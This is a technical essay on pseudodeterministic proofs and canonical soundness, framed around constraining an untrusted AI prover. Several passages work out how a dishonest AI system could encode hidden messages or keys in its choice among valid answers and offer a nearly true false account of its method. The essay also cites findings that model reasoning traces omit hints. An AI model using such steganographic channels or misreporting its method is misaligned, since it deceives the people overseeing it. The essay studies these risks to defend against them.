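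Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra use the term "refinement" for removing some answers without removing all of them. Removing a fixed number of answers is much easier. To eliminate the seven smallest non-residues, for example, the verifier can require the prover to send eight different non-residues and then output the largest. For p = 17, which has exactly eight, this always gives 14. But for p = 23, which has eleven, the prover can still choose among four outputs. For p = 5, which has only two, the verifier always rejects, although valid answers exist. A psdNP proof has to leave exactly one answer in all these cases.

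A problem may also have only one valid answer to begin with. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to find true-or-false values of variables that make a logical formula true. A formula may have no solutions, one solution or exponentially many. In *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986), Valiant and Vazirani proved that telling formulas with no solution from those with exactly one is as hard as SAT in general, if the reduction may use randomness, so the variation in the number of solutions is not what makes SAT hard.

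When a formula has at most one solution, any verifier that checks solutions correctly is canonically sound, because the prover has no second solution to send. Pseudodeterministic proofs deal with formulas that may have many solutions, where the verifier must single one out.

Valiant and Vazirani's method adds random constraints to a formula so that, with reasonable probability, exactly one solution remains, but which one remains depends on the coin flips. For example, the formula "a or b" has three solutions. Requiring a and b to be equal leaves only the solution where both are true. Requiring a to be false leaves only the one where b is true, and requiring b to be false leaves only the one where a is true.

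### Cooperation and the quality of the canonical answer

Canonical completeness requires that a suitable prover exist, but a given AI system may not be one. The definition doesn't limit the computing power an honest prover needs, so the system may be unable to find s(x) or to prove that it is canonical. It may also refuse to send anything, in which case the verifier rejects. The proof system still meets all three conditions even if a particular prover makes the verifier reject every time. Goemans and colleagues address the computing power problem by studying proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs less time than the best known method of finding any answer.

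The definition also requires nothing of s(x) except validity. Suppose the valid answers are all the programs of a certain length that pass a set of tests, and s(x) is the first of them in alphabetical order. If that program has a security flaw that the tests miss, an honest prover still has to deliver it. A prover that knows a safer program cannot get the verifier to output it, except with small probability, because canonical soundness blocks helpful substitutions as well as harmful ones. Someone who knew about the flaw could also have chosen the tests or the ordering so that the flawed program came first.

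## The inference from a unique output to a constrained prover, and where it fails

A pseudodeterministic proof leaves the prover no choice of answer because the verifier enforces a single one. A pseudodeterministic algorithm also has a single answer for each input, so it is easy to assume that it constrains an AI system in the same way. The reasoning would go like this:

1. The search problem R has a pseudodeterministic algorithm.
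2. Someone asks an AI system to solve R.
3. A verifier checks that the system's answer satisfies R.
4. Therefore, the system cannot choose among valid answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not make this inference; they describe the challenge of their setting as making uniqueness hold against a malicious prover as well as over the random coins. But the usual vocabulary makes the inference tempting. "The canonical non-residue modulo 17" sounds as if it depends only on 17, although different methods choose different numbers.

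### The missing premise

Premises 1 to 3 do not connect the algorithm to the answer that the verifier receives. Either of two further premises would do so:

- 2a. The system runs the algorithm once, as written and with random coins, and sends the output.
- 3a. The verifier rejects every answer except s(x).

With 2a, the conclusion follows, apart from the algorithm's small chance of error. But 2a assumes that the system is honest, and the argument is meant to reassure people who don't trust it. The word "once" matters too. Suppose the algorithm returns s(x) with probability 2/3, the minimum that the definition allows, and other valid answers the rest of the time. A system that runs it ten times has a 98% chance of getting at least one answer other than s(x), and can then send whichever output it prefers, even though it ran the algorithm faithfully each time. If voting has cut the error to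 one in a billion, getting a different answer takes about a billion runs.

If premise 3a holds, the conclusion follows whatever the system does. This premise amounts to canonical soundness, which requires a verifier that can tell s(x) from the other valid answers. Rewording the request does not provide such a verifier. If a user asks for "the output of Lenstra's method on 17" instead of "a non-residue modulo 17", only 6 is a correct response, but a verifier that still applies only Euler's criterion will also accept 11.

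Checking R is enough if x has only one valid answer, as in "What is 36 + 59?", but then the conclusion follows from premise 3 and the uniqueness of the valid answer, and premise 1 is not needed.

Premise 1 contributes nothing in the other cases either. It sets no limit on running time, so it holds for every search problem whose answers a program can check. Another program can try all the candidates in a fixed order, without using coins, and return the first valid one. For the social network, this program would go through the groups of 300 users and always return the same group of mutual friends. If the argument were valid, the program's existence would prevent an AI system from sending any other group. A polynomial time limit makes premise 1 harder to satisfy, but it does not connect the algorithm to the verifier.

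### What each definition quantifies over

The gap is also visible in the definitions. Goldreich (2025), in *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms*, gives a compact version of the one for algorithms. In the notation used so far, and leaving aside inputs with no valid answer, A is pseudodeterministic if for every x there is a valid answer s(x) such that

Pr_r[A(x, r) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3.

Canonical soundness of a verifier V requires that for every x there is a valid answer s(x) such that, for every prover P′,

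Pr_r[(P′, V)(x, r) is s(x) or ⊥] ≥ 2/3.

The letter r stands for the coins of the program that finds the answer in the first line, and for the verifier's coins in the second, where any program may find the answer. Uniqueness over the first program's coins therefore does not constrain a system that runs a different program, but uniqueness for every prover does.

Adding an adversary to the first definition may not close the gap, depending on what the adversary controls. *Faux Determinism* (Ben-David and Ebtehaj, 2026) studies algorithms that only have to look deterministic to an outsider with limited resources. Its definition fixes the algorithm except for a random seed, then lets the adversary choose a strategy, and then draws the seed. The adversary can query the seeded algorithm repeatedly, and wins by finding an input on which the algorithm fails.

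Their main example is the search for a 1 in a string where at least half the bits are 1s. Suppose the seed determines a list of k positions, and the algorithm returns the first position on the list that holds a 1. An adversary can ask about a string, change the bit at the returned position to 0, ask again, and repeat. After k questions it knows the whole list and can make the algorithm fail by writing a string with 0s in all k places. Ben-David and Ebtehaj construct a better algorithm that resists such attacks. But for both algorithms, the adversary is the one asking the questions. The definition doesn't cover a party that could choose the seed, which in the simple algorithm could put the positions it prefers at the top of the list.

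| Definition | What is random | What an adversary may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudodeterministic algorithm | The algorithm's coins, on every run | The input |
| Faux-deterministic algorithm | The algorithm's seed, drawn once | The input, after seeing answers to other inputs |
| Pseudodeterministic proof | The verifier's coins | The input and everything the prover does |

### The counterexample modulo 17

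For non-residues modulo 17, all three premises are true and the conclusion is false. Lenstra's method is a pseudodeterministic algorithm for finding a non-residue, and every honest run outputs 6. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a non-residue and the system sends 11. The verifier checks the answer with Euler's criterion and accepts it, because 11 is also a non-residue.

To test 11, the verifier computes 11² ≡ 2, 11⁴ ≡ 4 and 11⁸ ≡ 16 ≡ −1, and accepts. It would have accepted 6 as well, because 6 and 11 add up to 17 and so have the same square modulo 17. The system could also have sent 3, 5, 7, 10, 12 or 14. With eight accepted answers, its selection freedom is three bits. Lenstra's method does not change this, because the set of accepted answers depends only on p and the verifier.

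The amount an honest solver's answer varies can differ from the amount a dishonest prover can vary it. If the honest procedure picks random numbers until one passes the test, both amounts are three bits. With Lenstra's method, the honest solver's answer doesn't vary at all, but a dishonest prover can still vary it by three bits.

In one problem from Goldreich's paper, both quantities are above zero but differ widely. The task is to estimate the average of a function with a huge number of inputs and values between 0 and 1. An algorithm with a single typical answer would need exponentially many samples. Goldreich therefore allows two typical answers, so a simple algorithm works. It takes enough random samples to get close to the average, then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of the permitted error.

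If the permitted error is 0.01 and the true average is 0.425, the honest method almost always returns 0.42 or 0.43, so its output carries at most one bit. A verifier that accepts any number with six decimal places within 0.01 of the true average would accept 20,001 numbers, from 0.415000 to 0.435000, so a dishonest prover could encode more than 14 bits in its choice.

### How the freedom adds up

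When a system answers several questions and the verifier checks each answer separately, the numbers of valid answers multiply, so the bits add. The primes 17, 19, 23 and 29 have 8, 9, 11 and 14 non-residues, which allow 11,088 combinations of valid answers, or about 13.4 bits. A thousand different 256-bit primes give about 255,000 bits, enough for some 5,000 words of plain English text, and every answer would still be a correct non-residue.

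Small choices also add up. When asked for a square root modulo p, the prover can send either of the two roots, so its answer can carry one bit. Over 256 such requests, the answers can carry a 256-bit encryption key.

Honest solvers can keep the corresponding total very low. Goldreich proves that if an efficient algorithm has at most m typical answers to each question, another efficient algorithm can answer t questions with at most t(m − 1) + 1 typical combinations of answers. A thousand questions with two typical answers each then have at most 1,001 typical combinations, or just under 10 bits.

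One way to achieve this for m = 2 is to estimate how often the original algorithm gives the smaller answer to each question, and to compare all the estimates with the same random threshold. The new algorithm gives the smaller answer wherever the estimate is above the threshold. As the threshold rises, each question switches from the smaller answer to the larger one at most once, so a thousand questions produce at most 1,001 combinations, unless the threshold falls very close to one of the frequencies. A dishonest prover can ignore the threshold and pick each of the thousand answers separately, which gives it 2^1000 combinations, or 1,000 bits.

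### Consistent answers

A defender of the argument might say that the system must be running the pseudodeterministic algorithm because it gives the same answer every time anyone asks.

A unique output shows at most that the system is running some pseudodeterministic algorithm. A program that always returns 11 for p = 17 meets Goldreich's definition, with s(17) = 11. The definition requires one valid answer to come up with high probability but doesn't restrict which one. *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* similarly points out that a pseudodeterministic algorithm must compute some function. Any function that assigns a valid answer to every input qualifies, including one a dishonest system has picked for its own purposes.

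For the four primes above, there are 11,088 consistent solvers. Lenstra's method, which gives 6, 18, 22 and 12, is only one of them. Observing that a system never changes its answers doesn't show which solver it is.

Consistency limits how much information a system can send through answers to a repeated question. If it must always give the same answer for p = 17, asking ten times yields three bits in total rather than thirty. But the system can still send a long message by assigning a different piece to each prime and giving the same piece whenever that prime is repeated.

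A system can get this kind of consistency from almost any randomized method by choosing the random seed once and keeping it. Ben-David and Ebtehaj start with a randomized algorithm that solves a problem by looking at k input positions and a verifier that checks answers by looking at v. From these they construct a seeded algorithm that uses on the order of (v + k)t look-ups, where the designer chooses t. An adversary that asks fewer than 2^√t questions (up to a constant in the exponent) has almost no chance of finding an input on which the algorithm fails. The adversary sees correct and repeatable answers, although another seed may give different ones.

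### Reported methods

The system might also say that it used Lenstra's method. Euler's criterion takes only p and the proposed answer as inputs, so nothing the system says about how it found 11 affects whether the verifier accepts that answer.

A language model's account of its own calculation can be wrong even when the answer is right, which might mislead a user who treats the statement as evidence. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. Two internal paths worked in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but have to develop their own ways of doing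 it. If so, a model can misdescribe its method without intending to deceive.

The mismatch does not affect the output for a sum, because 95 is the only valid answer. When a problem has many valid answers, the method actually used can determine which one the user gets.

More recent work suggests the problem goes well beyond arithmetic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review evidence that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what determined its answer. In one experiment they cite, the prompts contained a hint that gave an answer away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can overstate the problem, and they still recommend using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but they argue that people shouldn't accept it as an explanation without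 further checks. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) observes that two runs can give the same answer and similarly plausible explanations through different internal computations.

A dishonest system could also support its choice with a nearly true account. To justify 11, it might report that it started from 16 and took square roots three times, getting 4, 2 and 11. Each number is a square root of the one before. The system departs from Lenstra's method only at the last step, where the method keeps 6 because it is the smaller root.

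### When the verifier can run the algorithm

The best reply is that the verifier can run the algorithm itself and reject any other answer. For non-residues, this makes premise 3a true, but then the verifier doesn't need the prover.

This creates a dilemma for the original argument. If the pseudodeterministic algorithm runs in polynomial time, the verifier can in principle run it too and need not rely on an untrusted system's choice of answer. If the algorithm is too slow for the verifier, as with trying every group of 300 users, the verifier needs help but cannot use the algorithm to check which valid answer it has received.

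In practice, a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow for a particular user. One example from Goemans and colleagues is finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. The simple algorithm takes time proportional to n², while their verifier needs about n^1.5, which for a million numbers is roughly a thousand times less, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The saving comes from a proof that the prover supplies, not from the mere existence of an algorithm with a unique answer.

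### What the algorithmic results provide

Pseudodeterministic algorithms meet their definition, so none of this is a criticism of them. Agarwala and Varma call their benefit replicability, and *On Pseudo-Deterministic Query Complexity* connects it to reproducibility in science, where randomness enters at many stages.

Replicability can help even people who distrust one another if each of them can run the program, as in Gat and Goldwasser's example of a group that needs a common cryptographic parameter. But if a central authority computes the parameter and broadcasts it, the authority might have chosen its randomness to produce a parameter with a weakness that only it knows, as Goemans and colleagues point out. Their remedy is a pseudodeterministic proof that the parameter is canonical, which leaves the authority no choice of what to broadcast. According to Ben-David and Ebtehaj, no one has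 yet found a compelling use for pseudodeterminism in cryptography.

The algorithms also provide a target for premise 3a, because they define an s(x) that a prover could be required to justify. For Lenstra's method, the justification is short, since the prover only sends the successive roots 4, 2 and 6. The verifier checks that there are three roots, that each one squares to the number before it modulo 17, starting from 16, and that none is larger than 8. The sequence 4, 2, 11 fails the last check, and every sequence that passes all the checks ends in 6. For a larger prime, with p − 1 = 2^k·Q and Q odd, the verifier does k − 1 squarings instead of extracting k − 1 square roots. It uses no randomness and doesn't need to know how the prover found the roots.

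## How a prover can show that its answer is the canonical one

A prover can justify Lenstra's 6 by sending the square roots that lead to it. Most search problems have no such chain of forced steps, but the prover can often justify its answer another way. The verifier's designer puts all possible answers in a fixed order and makes the first valid one canonical. The prover then has to show that its answer is valid and that no earlier answer is valid.

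A proof that the answer is valid still lets the prover choose any valid answer. The prover must also prove that no valid answer comes earlier in the order. This constrains its choice, because a prover that gave a later valid answer would have to prove a false claim.

### Three numbers that sum to zero

In the 3-SUM problem, the input is three lists of integers, and a valid answer takes one number from each list so that the three sum to zero. Take

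A = (5, 1, 2), B = (3, 4), C = (−4, −5, −6).

Four triples are valid: (1, 3, −4), (1, 4, −5), (2, 3, −5) and (2, 4, −6). A verifier that only checks that the three numbers sum to zero accepts all four, so the prover has 2 bits of freedom in choosing which one to give.

Goemans and colleagues order the triples by position in the lists, comparing positions in A first, then in B, then in C. Size plays no part, so 5 comes before 1. The canonical triple is (1, 3, −4), and the prover sends it with proofs of three statements:

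- No valid triple uses a number that comes before 1 in A.
- No valid triple uses 1 together with a number that comes before 3 in B.
- No valid triple uses 1 and 3 together with a number that comes before −4 in C.

The last two are trivially true, since 3 and −4 are the first numbers in their lists. Only the first statement, that 5 is in no valid triple, needs proof. With lists this short, the verifier can check it directly: 5 plus a number from B is 8 or 9, and C contains neither −8 nor −9.

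Suppose the prover wants the verifier to output (2, 3, −5) instead. It would have to prove that neither 5 nor 1 is in any valid triple, but 1 is in one, because 1 + 3 − 4 = 0. If it tries (1, 4, −5), it has to prove that no valid triple uses both 1 and 3, which the same sum disproves.

The pattern works for any answer y that splits into parts y₁, …, y_k. The prover gives k proofs of absence, where the i-th shows that no valid answer agrees with y on the first i − 1 parts and has an earlier i-th part. Together they rule out every valid answer that comes before y, because the first part where such an answer differs from y must be earlier than y's. Gat and Goldwasser's method for polynomials also works part by part, but the algorithm tests each case itself using random evaluations. Here the prover supplies the evidence, so the verifier only has to check that y is valid and check the k proofs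 of absence.

### Proving absence by counting

For long lists, the verifier needs a shorter proof that no triple sums to zero. Marco Carmosino and colleagues found one in 2016, and Goemans and colleagues showed that a prover can produce it in roughly n² time for lists of n numbers.

To prove that no three of the given numbers sum to zero, the prover picks a prime p and lists every triple that sums to zero modulo p. Any triple that sums to zero also does so modulo p, but some triples will sum to zero only modulo p. The verifier therefore checks that none of the listed triples actually sums to zero. It also checks, by counting, that the list is complete.

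To see how, take the part of the example that needs a proof, with 5 as the only number in the first list. The six possible sums are 4, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 3. If the prover picks p = 3, there are two false alarms, (5, 3, −5) and (5, 4, −6), which both sum to 3. The verifier turns each list into a polynomial, with a term x^r for each number that leaves the remainder r when divided by 3. The number 5 leaves 2, the numbers in B leave 0 and 1, and those in C leave 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying the polynomials gives

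x² · (1 + x) · (x² + x + 1) = x² + 2x³ + 2x⁴ + x⁵.

Each triple contributes one term to this product, whose exponent is the sum of the three remainders. The only term with an exponent divisible by 3 is 2x³, so exactly two triples sum to zero modulo 3. The prover has listed two different triples that do, so the list is complete. Neither sums to exactly zero, so no triple with 5 does.

A dishonest prover cannot get around this by choosing a different prime. If a valid triple existed, the count would include it for every p. To match the count, the prover would have to list it, and the verifier would see that its sum is zero.

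A prime that is too small produces many false alarms and a long list, while one that is too large produces long polynomials. There are n³ triples, and a nonzero sum has at most about log n different prime factors. So if the prover picks at random from the first N primes, there will typically be around n³/N false alarms, ignoring logarithmic factors. The fast Fourier transform multiplies the polynomials in time close to N. Setting N = n^1.5 makes the number of false alarms and the multiplication time both about n^1.5. At least half of these primes are good enough, so an honest prover needs about two tries on average. Two honest provers may well send different primes, but the verifier outputs the same triple.

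Other problems have different proofs of absence. In the hitting set problem, the input is two collections of sets, and a valid answer is a set from the first collection that shares an element with every set in the second. Suppose the first collection is {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and the second is {3, 5}, {1, 2}. Both {1, 3} and {2, 3} are valid, and {1, 3} is canonical because it comes first. To rule out {1, 2}, the prover points to {3, 5}, which shares no element with it. In general, the prover names one such set for each earlier candidate, and the verifier can check them all in time proportional to the size of the input.

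For the orthogonal vectors problem, the proof of absence needs random coins. The input is n vectors of d zeros and ones, and a valid answer is a pair with no 1 in the same position. If the vectors are 111, 110, 001 and 100, the numbers of vectors orthogonal to each are 0, 1, 2 and 1. The zero shows that 111 is in no valid pair, so the first valid pair starts with 110. The verifier can find its partner, 001, by comparing 110 with the others.

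Computing all n counts directly takes about n²d steps. Ryan Williams showed how to encode them in a single polynomial whose values at n fixed points are the counts. The prover sends the polynomial's coefficients, and the verifier tests the polynomial at one random point, much as in the earlier example with two straight lines. With a million vectors of length 100, the degree is at most 200 million. If the verifier picks its point from 10^18 values, a false polynomial passes with probability at most one in five billion. Once the polynomial has passed, the verifier computes the counts with a fast algorithm for evaluating a polynomial at many points. This is a psdMA proof, whereas the proofs for 3-SUM and hitting set use no randomness.

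### Linear programming: one optimum and one certificate

A linear program asks for the largest value of a linear expression, the objective, subject to linear constraints. For example, maximize x₁ + x₂ subject to

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≤ 3, x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

The maximum is 4, and every point on the line segment from (1, 3) to (3, 1) reaches it. If the verifier accepts coordinates with three decimal places, the prover can choose among 2,001 optimal points, so its choice can encode about 11 bits.

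Goemans and colleagues choose the lexicographically greatest optimum as the canonical one. This is the optimum with the largest x₁, with ties broken by the largest x₂, and so on. Here it is (3, 1). The prover could justify it with a separate certificate for each variable, but after a small change to the objective, a single certificate is enough.

The change adds ε to the coefficient of x₁, ε² to that of x₂, and so on. With ε = 0.1, the new objective is 1.1x₁ + 1.01x₂. The point (3, 1) scores 4.31, (2, 2) scores 4.22, and (1, 3) scores 4.13, so (3, 1) is now the only optimum.

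ε must be small enough that the bonuses only break ties between equally good solutions, and that the bonuses on later variables never outweigh the bonus on an earlier one. Goemans and colleagues take ε = 2^(−3L−2), where L grows with the size of the program and of the numbers in it. Only corner points of the allowed region need to be compared, and their coordinates are fractions with values and denominators below 2^L. Two corners that differ in the original objective therefore differ by more than 2^(−2L). The bonuses can change the comparison by only about 2^L · ε = 2^(−2L−2), a quarter of that minimum difference. A similar calculation shows that an earlier variable always outweighs the later ones.

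It remains to prove that (3, 1) is optimal for the new objective. The prover does this with a dual solution, which is a set of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint. In the example, the multipliers are 1.01 for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, 0.09 for x₁ ≤ 3 and 0 for x₂ ≤ 3. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them up gives

1.1x₁ + 1.01x₂ ≤ 4.04 + 0.27 = 4.31.

So no allowed point scores more than 4.31, and (3, 1) scores exactly that. The inequality also shows that (3, 1) is the only optimum. A point can reach 4.31 only if it meets both constraints with equality, and (3, 1) is the only point where x₁ = 3 and x₁ + x₂ = 4.

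Strong duality, a basic theorem of linear programming, guarantees that an honest prover can find multipliers whose bound equals the optimum. A dishonest prover that sends (2, 2) cannot find multipliers whose bound equals the value at that point, because every valid bound is at least 4.31, the value at (3, 1). The verifier adds the bonuses itself, then checks that the point and the multipliers meet their constraints and that the point's value equals the bound. Without the bonuses, the same check would accept every point on the segment.

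### Graph isomorphism: the verifier does the last step

In the examples so far, the prover has to find the canonical answer. Goldwasser and colleagues give a proof for graph isomorphism in which the prover can send any valid answer, and the verifier converts it into the canonical one.

An isomorphism between two networks is a relabelling of the points of one that turns it into the other. Let G₁ be the ring 1–2–3–4–1 and G₂ the ring 1–3–2–4–1. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 stands for the isomorphism that sends point 1 of G₁ to point 2 of G₂, point 2 to point 4, point 3 to point 1 and point 4 to point 3. There are eight isomorphisms, because point 1 can go to any of the four points and the ring can then run in either direction. Choosing among them gives the prover 3 bits of selection freedom. The first isomorphism in dictionary order is 1, 3, 2, 4.

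The verifier also needs the automorphism group of G₁, which is the set of all relabellings that turn G₁ into itself. Applying an automorphism of G₁ and then an isomorphism gives another isomorphism, and any one isomorphism yields all the others in this way. So with the whole group, the verifier can find the first isomorphism from whichever one it received.

Suppose the prover sends 2, 4, 1, 3. The verifier first makes the image of point 1 as small as possible. Swapping points 1 and 3 is an automorphism of G₁, and applying it gives 1, 4, 2, 3. The verifier then keeps the image of point 1 fixed and makes the image of point 2 as small as possible. Swapping points 2 and 4 is an automorphism that leaves point 1 in place, and applying it gives 1, 3, 2, 4. The other seven valid lists the prover could send lead to the same result.

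A large network can have too many automorphisms to list, so the prover sends generators, a small set that can be combined to produce all the others. For the ring, a quarter turn and the swap of 2 and 4 generate all eight automorphisms. Standard algorithms for permutation groups then find the automorphisms that keep the first few points fixed, and the verifier needs to compare only a limited number of candidates at each step.

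The prover must prove that its generators produce every automorphism. Otherwise it could pass off the identity as the only one, and the verifier, with no other automorphism to improve the isomorphism it received, would output that isomorphism unchanged. Rudolf Mathon showed in 1979 how to find the whole group by asking whether the two networks in each of on the order of n⁴ pairs are isomorphic. For example, to find out whether some automorphism sends point 1 to point 2, one can mark point 1 in one copy of G₁ and point 2 in another, and ask whether the marked copies are isomorphic.

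To show that a pair of networks is isomorphic, the prover sends an isomorphism and the verifier checks it. When the prover claims that a pair is not isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the claim is true, a powerful prover can always tell. If the networks are in fact isomorphic, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. With 60 repetitions for each of 100 million pairs, the chance that any false claim passes is below one in ten billion. These exchanges can run in parallel, so the number of rounds stays constant.

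Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that follows the part-by-part pattern directly. In the example, the prover sends 1, 3, 2, 4 and shows at each position that no smaller entry is possible. Only the 3 needs an argument. The prover must show that no isomorphism maps both point 1 to 1 and point 2 to 2, which is true because points 1 and 2 are neighbours in G₁ but not in G₂.

In both versions, the prover only needs to be able to decide whether networks are isomorphic. László Babai's algorithm does this in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

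### How much time the verifier saves

The table gives the running times that Goemans and colleagues prove, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and, for linear programming, a factor for numerical precision. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps. The last column gives the minimum time that researchers had conjectured for finding an answer.

| Problem | Verifier | Honest prover | Conjectured time to find an answer |
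|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, n variables and constraints | n² | n^ω | No standard conjecture |
| 3-SUM, n numbers per list | n^1.5 | n² | n² (refuted in October 2026) |
| Zero-weight triangle, n points | n^(2+ω/3) | n³ | n³ (refuted in October 2026) |
| Hitting set, total size m | m | m² | m² |
| Orthogonal vectors, n vectors of length d | nd | n²d² | n², for d growing faster than log n |
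| k-clique, n points | n^(⌊k/2⌋+2) | n^k | n^(ωk/3) |
| Graph isomorphism, n points | polynomial | quasipolynomial | No standard conjecture |

The zero-weight triangle problem is to find three points, all linked to each other, whose link weights sum to zero. Its proof also uses counting modulo a prime. The k-clique problem is to find k points that are all linked to each other, and its proof is similar to the one for orthogonal vectors.

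The verifiers' running times and canonical soundness are proven. Only the claim that the verifier needs the prover rests on conjectures. If someone found an algorithm for 3-SUM that runs in n^1.5 time, the proof would still constrain the prover, but there would be little reason to use it, because an algorithm that quickly decides whether any valid triple exists can also find the first one by binary search through each list in turn.

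For linear programming, the saving is relative to the best known algorithms. When Goemans and colleagues wrote, the matrix multiplication exponent ω was about 2.37. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since brought matrix multiplication down to n^(2.25+ε). This may narrow the gap between solving and verifying, but no verifier can do better than n² in general, because it must read the input, and a program with n variables and n constraints can contain n² numbers. The same improvement speeds up the verifier for zero-weight triangles from about n^2.79 to about n^2.75.

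For k-clique, the verifier saves time only when k is large enough. Fast matrix multiplication finds a k-clique in time n^(ωk/3) when k is divisible by 3 (Fischer, 2026, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*). With ω = 2.25, this search takes n^4.5 for k = 6, which is faster than the n^5 needed by the verifier in the table. For k = 9, the search takes n^6.75 and the verifier n^6. For a group of 300 mutual friends, the verifier's bound is n^152, so the proof is of no practical use there.

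### The refutations of October 2026

The conjectures for 3-SUM and zero-weight triangle were the first to be refuted. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3-SUM in O(n^1.9992) time and zero-weight triangle in O(n^2.9983), using an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. Both verifiers in the table are still much faster. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n².

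The gap no longer follows from any accepted conjecture. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests a replacement, that no algorithm solves 3-SUM in O(n^(1.5−ε)) time for any fixed ε > 0. The gap would not follow from this conjecture either, because it allows an algorithm that runs in n^1.5 time, which the verifier could run without the prover.

The assumption that orthogonal vectors is hard lost support in a different way. The main argument for it came from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns k-SAT, the version of SAT where the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, each with at most k alternatives. The original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. SETH is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which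 k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) time.

Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the algorithm OpenAI used to refute both ETH and SETH. For every fixed k, it solves k-SAT in about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) time. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every c > 0, the algorithm is faster than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes ETH, and therefore SETH, which implies ETH.

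In 2005, Ryan Williams published the reduction that links SETH to orthogonal vectors. It splits the n variables of a formula into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible settings. It then makes a vector for each setting, with one position per clause, and writes 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. A vector from the first half is orthogonal to one from the second exactly when every clause has a 0 in at least one of them, which means that the two settings together satisfy the formula. Each side has about N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so an algorithm for orthogonal vectors that runs in N^(2−ε) time would solve the formula in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) time and contradict SETH.

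The reduction runs only from satisfiability to orthogonal vectors, and shows that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would refute SETH. Since SETH has turned out to be false for another reason, the reduction is no longer evidence for or against such an algorithm. As Fortnow says, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true.

The question was still open in November 2026. In *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, Chukhin (2026) reports that the best known algorithm for vectors of length c·log n takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) time, so its advantage over trying all pairs shrinks as c grows. Nobody knows how to turn the new satisfiability algorithms into a faster one. A second argument for hardness also no longer holds, at least for somewhat longer vectors, because it relied on the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which Fischer refuted in the same month with the help of AI models.

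Chukhin proves a lower bound without assuming any hypothesis, but only for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers. For every ε > 0, such circuits need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve orthogonal vectors, provided the vectors' length is a large enough power of log n. This is weak evidence about ordinary programs, because the same kind of circuit needs exponentially many gates to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which a program can do in one pass.

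The remaining evidence is mostly that people have tried for a long time and failed. This evidence is weaker than it was in September 2026, because the conjectures about 3-SUM and shortest paths had the same kind of support and were refuted within weeks. The hitting set problem is in a similar position. *When Shall We k Meet Again?* (2026) lists its hardness as a separate conjecture rather than as a consequence of SETH.

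For k-clique, the gap in the table relies on the conjecture that n^(ωk/3) is close to the best possible running time. ETH is weaker and does not imply the gap, because it only rules out algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than k. An n^(k/2) search algorithm would be consistent with ETH, but it would remove the verifier's advantage, since the verifier's exponent is also about k/2.

None of this has a practical effect on satisfiability yet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm behind OpenAI's best bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and an input larger than that is too large for any computer to store.

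### Which problems have such proofs

Proofs of absence are one way to show that an answer is canonical. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every constant-round method. The theorem resembles the result that pseudodeterministic algorithms are deterministic programs with access to BPP decision problems.

An oracle is a perfect solver for a decision problem. The class AM contains the decision problems in which a prover can convince a verifier of every "yes" in a constant number of rounds, and coAM contains those in which it can do so for every "no". In a problem that belongs to both, the prover can establish whichever answer is true and, except with small probability, cannot establish the other. For a promise problem, as with promise-BPP, this needs to hold only for certain questions. The theorem says:

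- psdAM contains exactly the search problems that a deterministic polynomial-time program can solve with an oracle for promise-(AM ∩ coAM).
- psdNP contains exactly those that such a program can solve with an oracle for promise-(NP ∩ coNP).

In both cases, whenever x has a valid answer, the program must make only queries that satisfy the promise. A corresponding statement holds for psdMA.

One half of the proof turns the program into a proof system. The prover runs the program, sends the verifier every question the program asks along with its answer, and proves all the answers in parallel. The verifier runs the program itself, using these answers in place of the oracle. If the prover lies, every answer before its first false one is true, so the program really does ask the question that gets the false answer, and the promise covers that question. The prover therefore has to prove something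 false and will almost certainly fail.

The other half starts from a pseudodeterministic proof and, as in the BPP result, recovers s(x) by asking about one bit at a time. To prove that a bit is 0 or that it is 1, the prover runs the pseudodeterministic proof and the verifier checks that bit of the output. This works because the output can only be s(x) or ⊥, and it would fail with ordinary soundness. For p = 17, a verifier that uses only Euler's criterion accepts both 6 (00110 in binary) and 11 (01011). A prover could convince this verifier that the second bit from the left is 0 by sending 6, or that it is 1 by sending 11.

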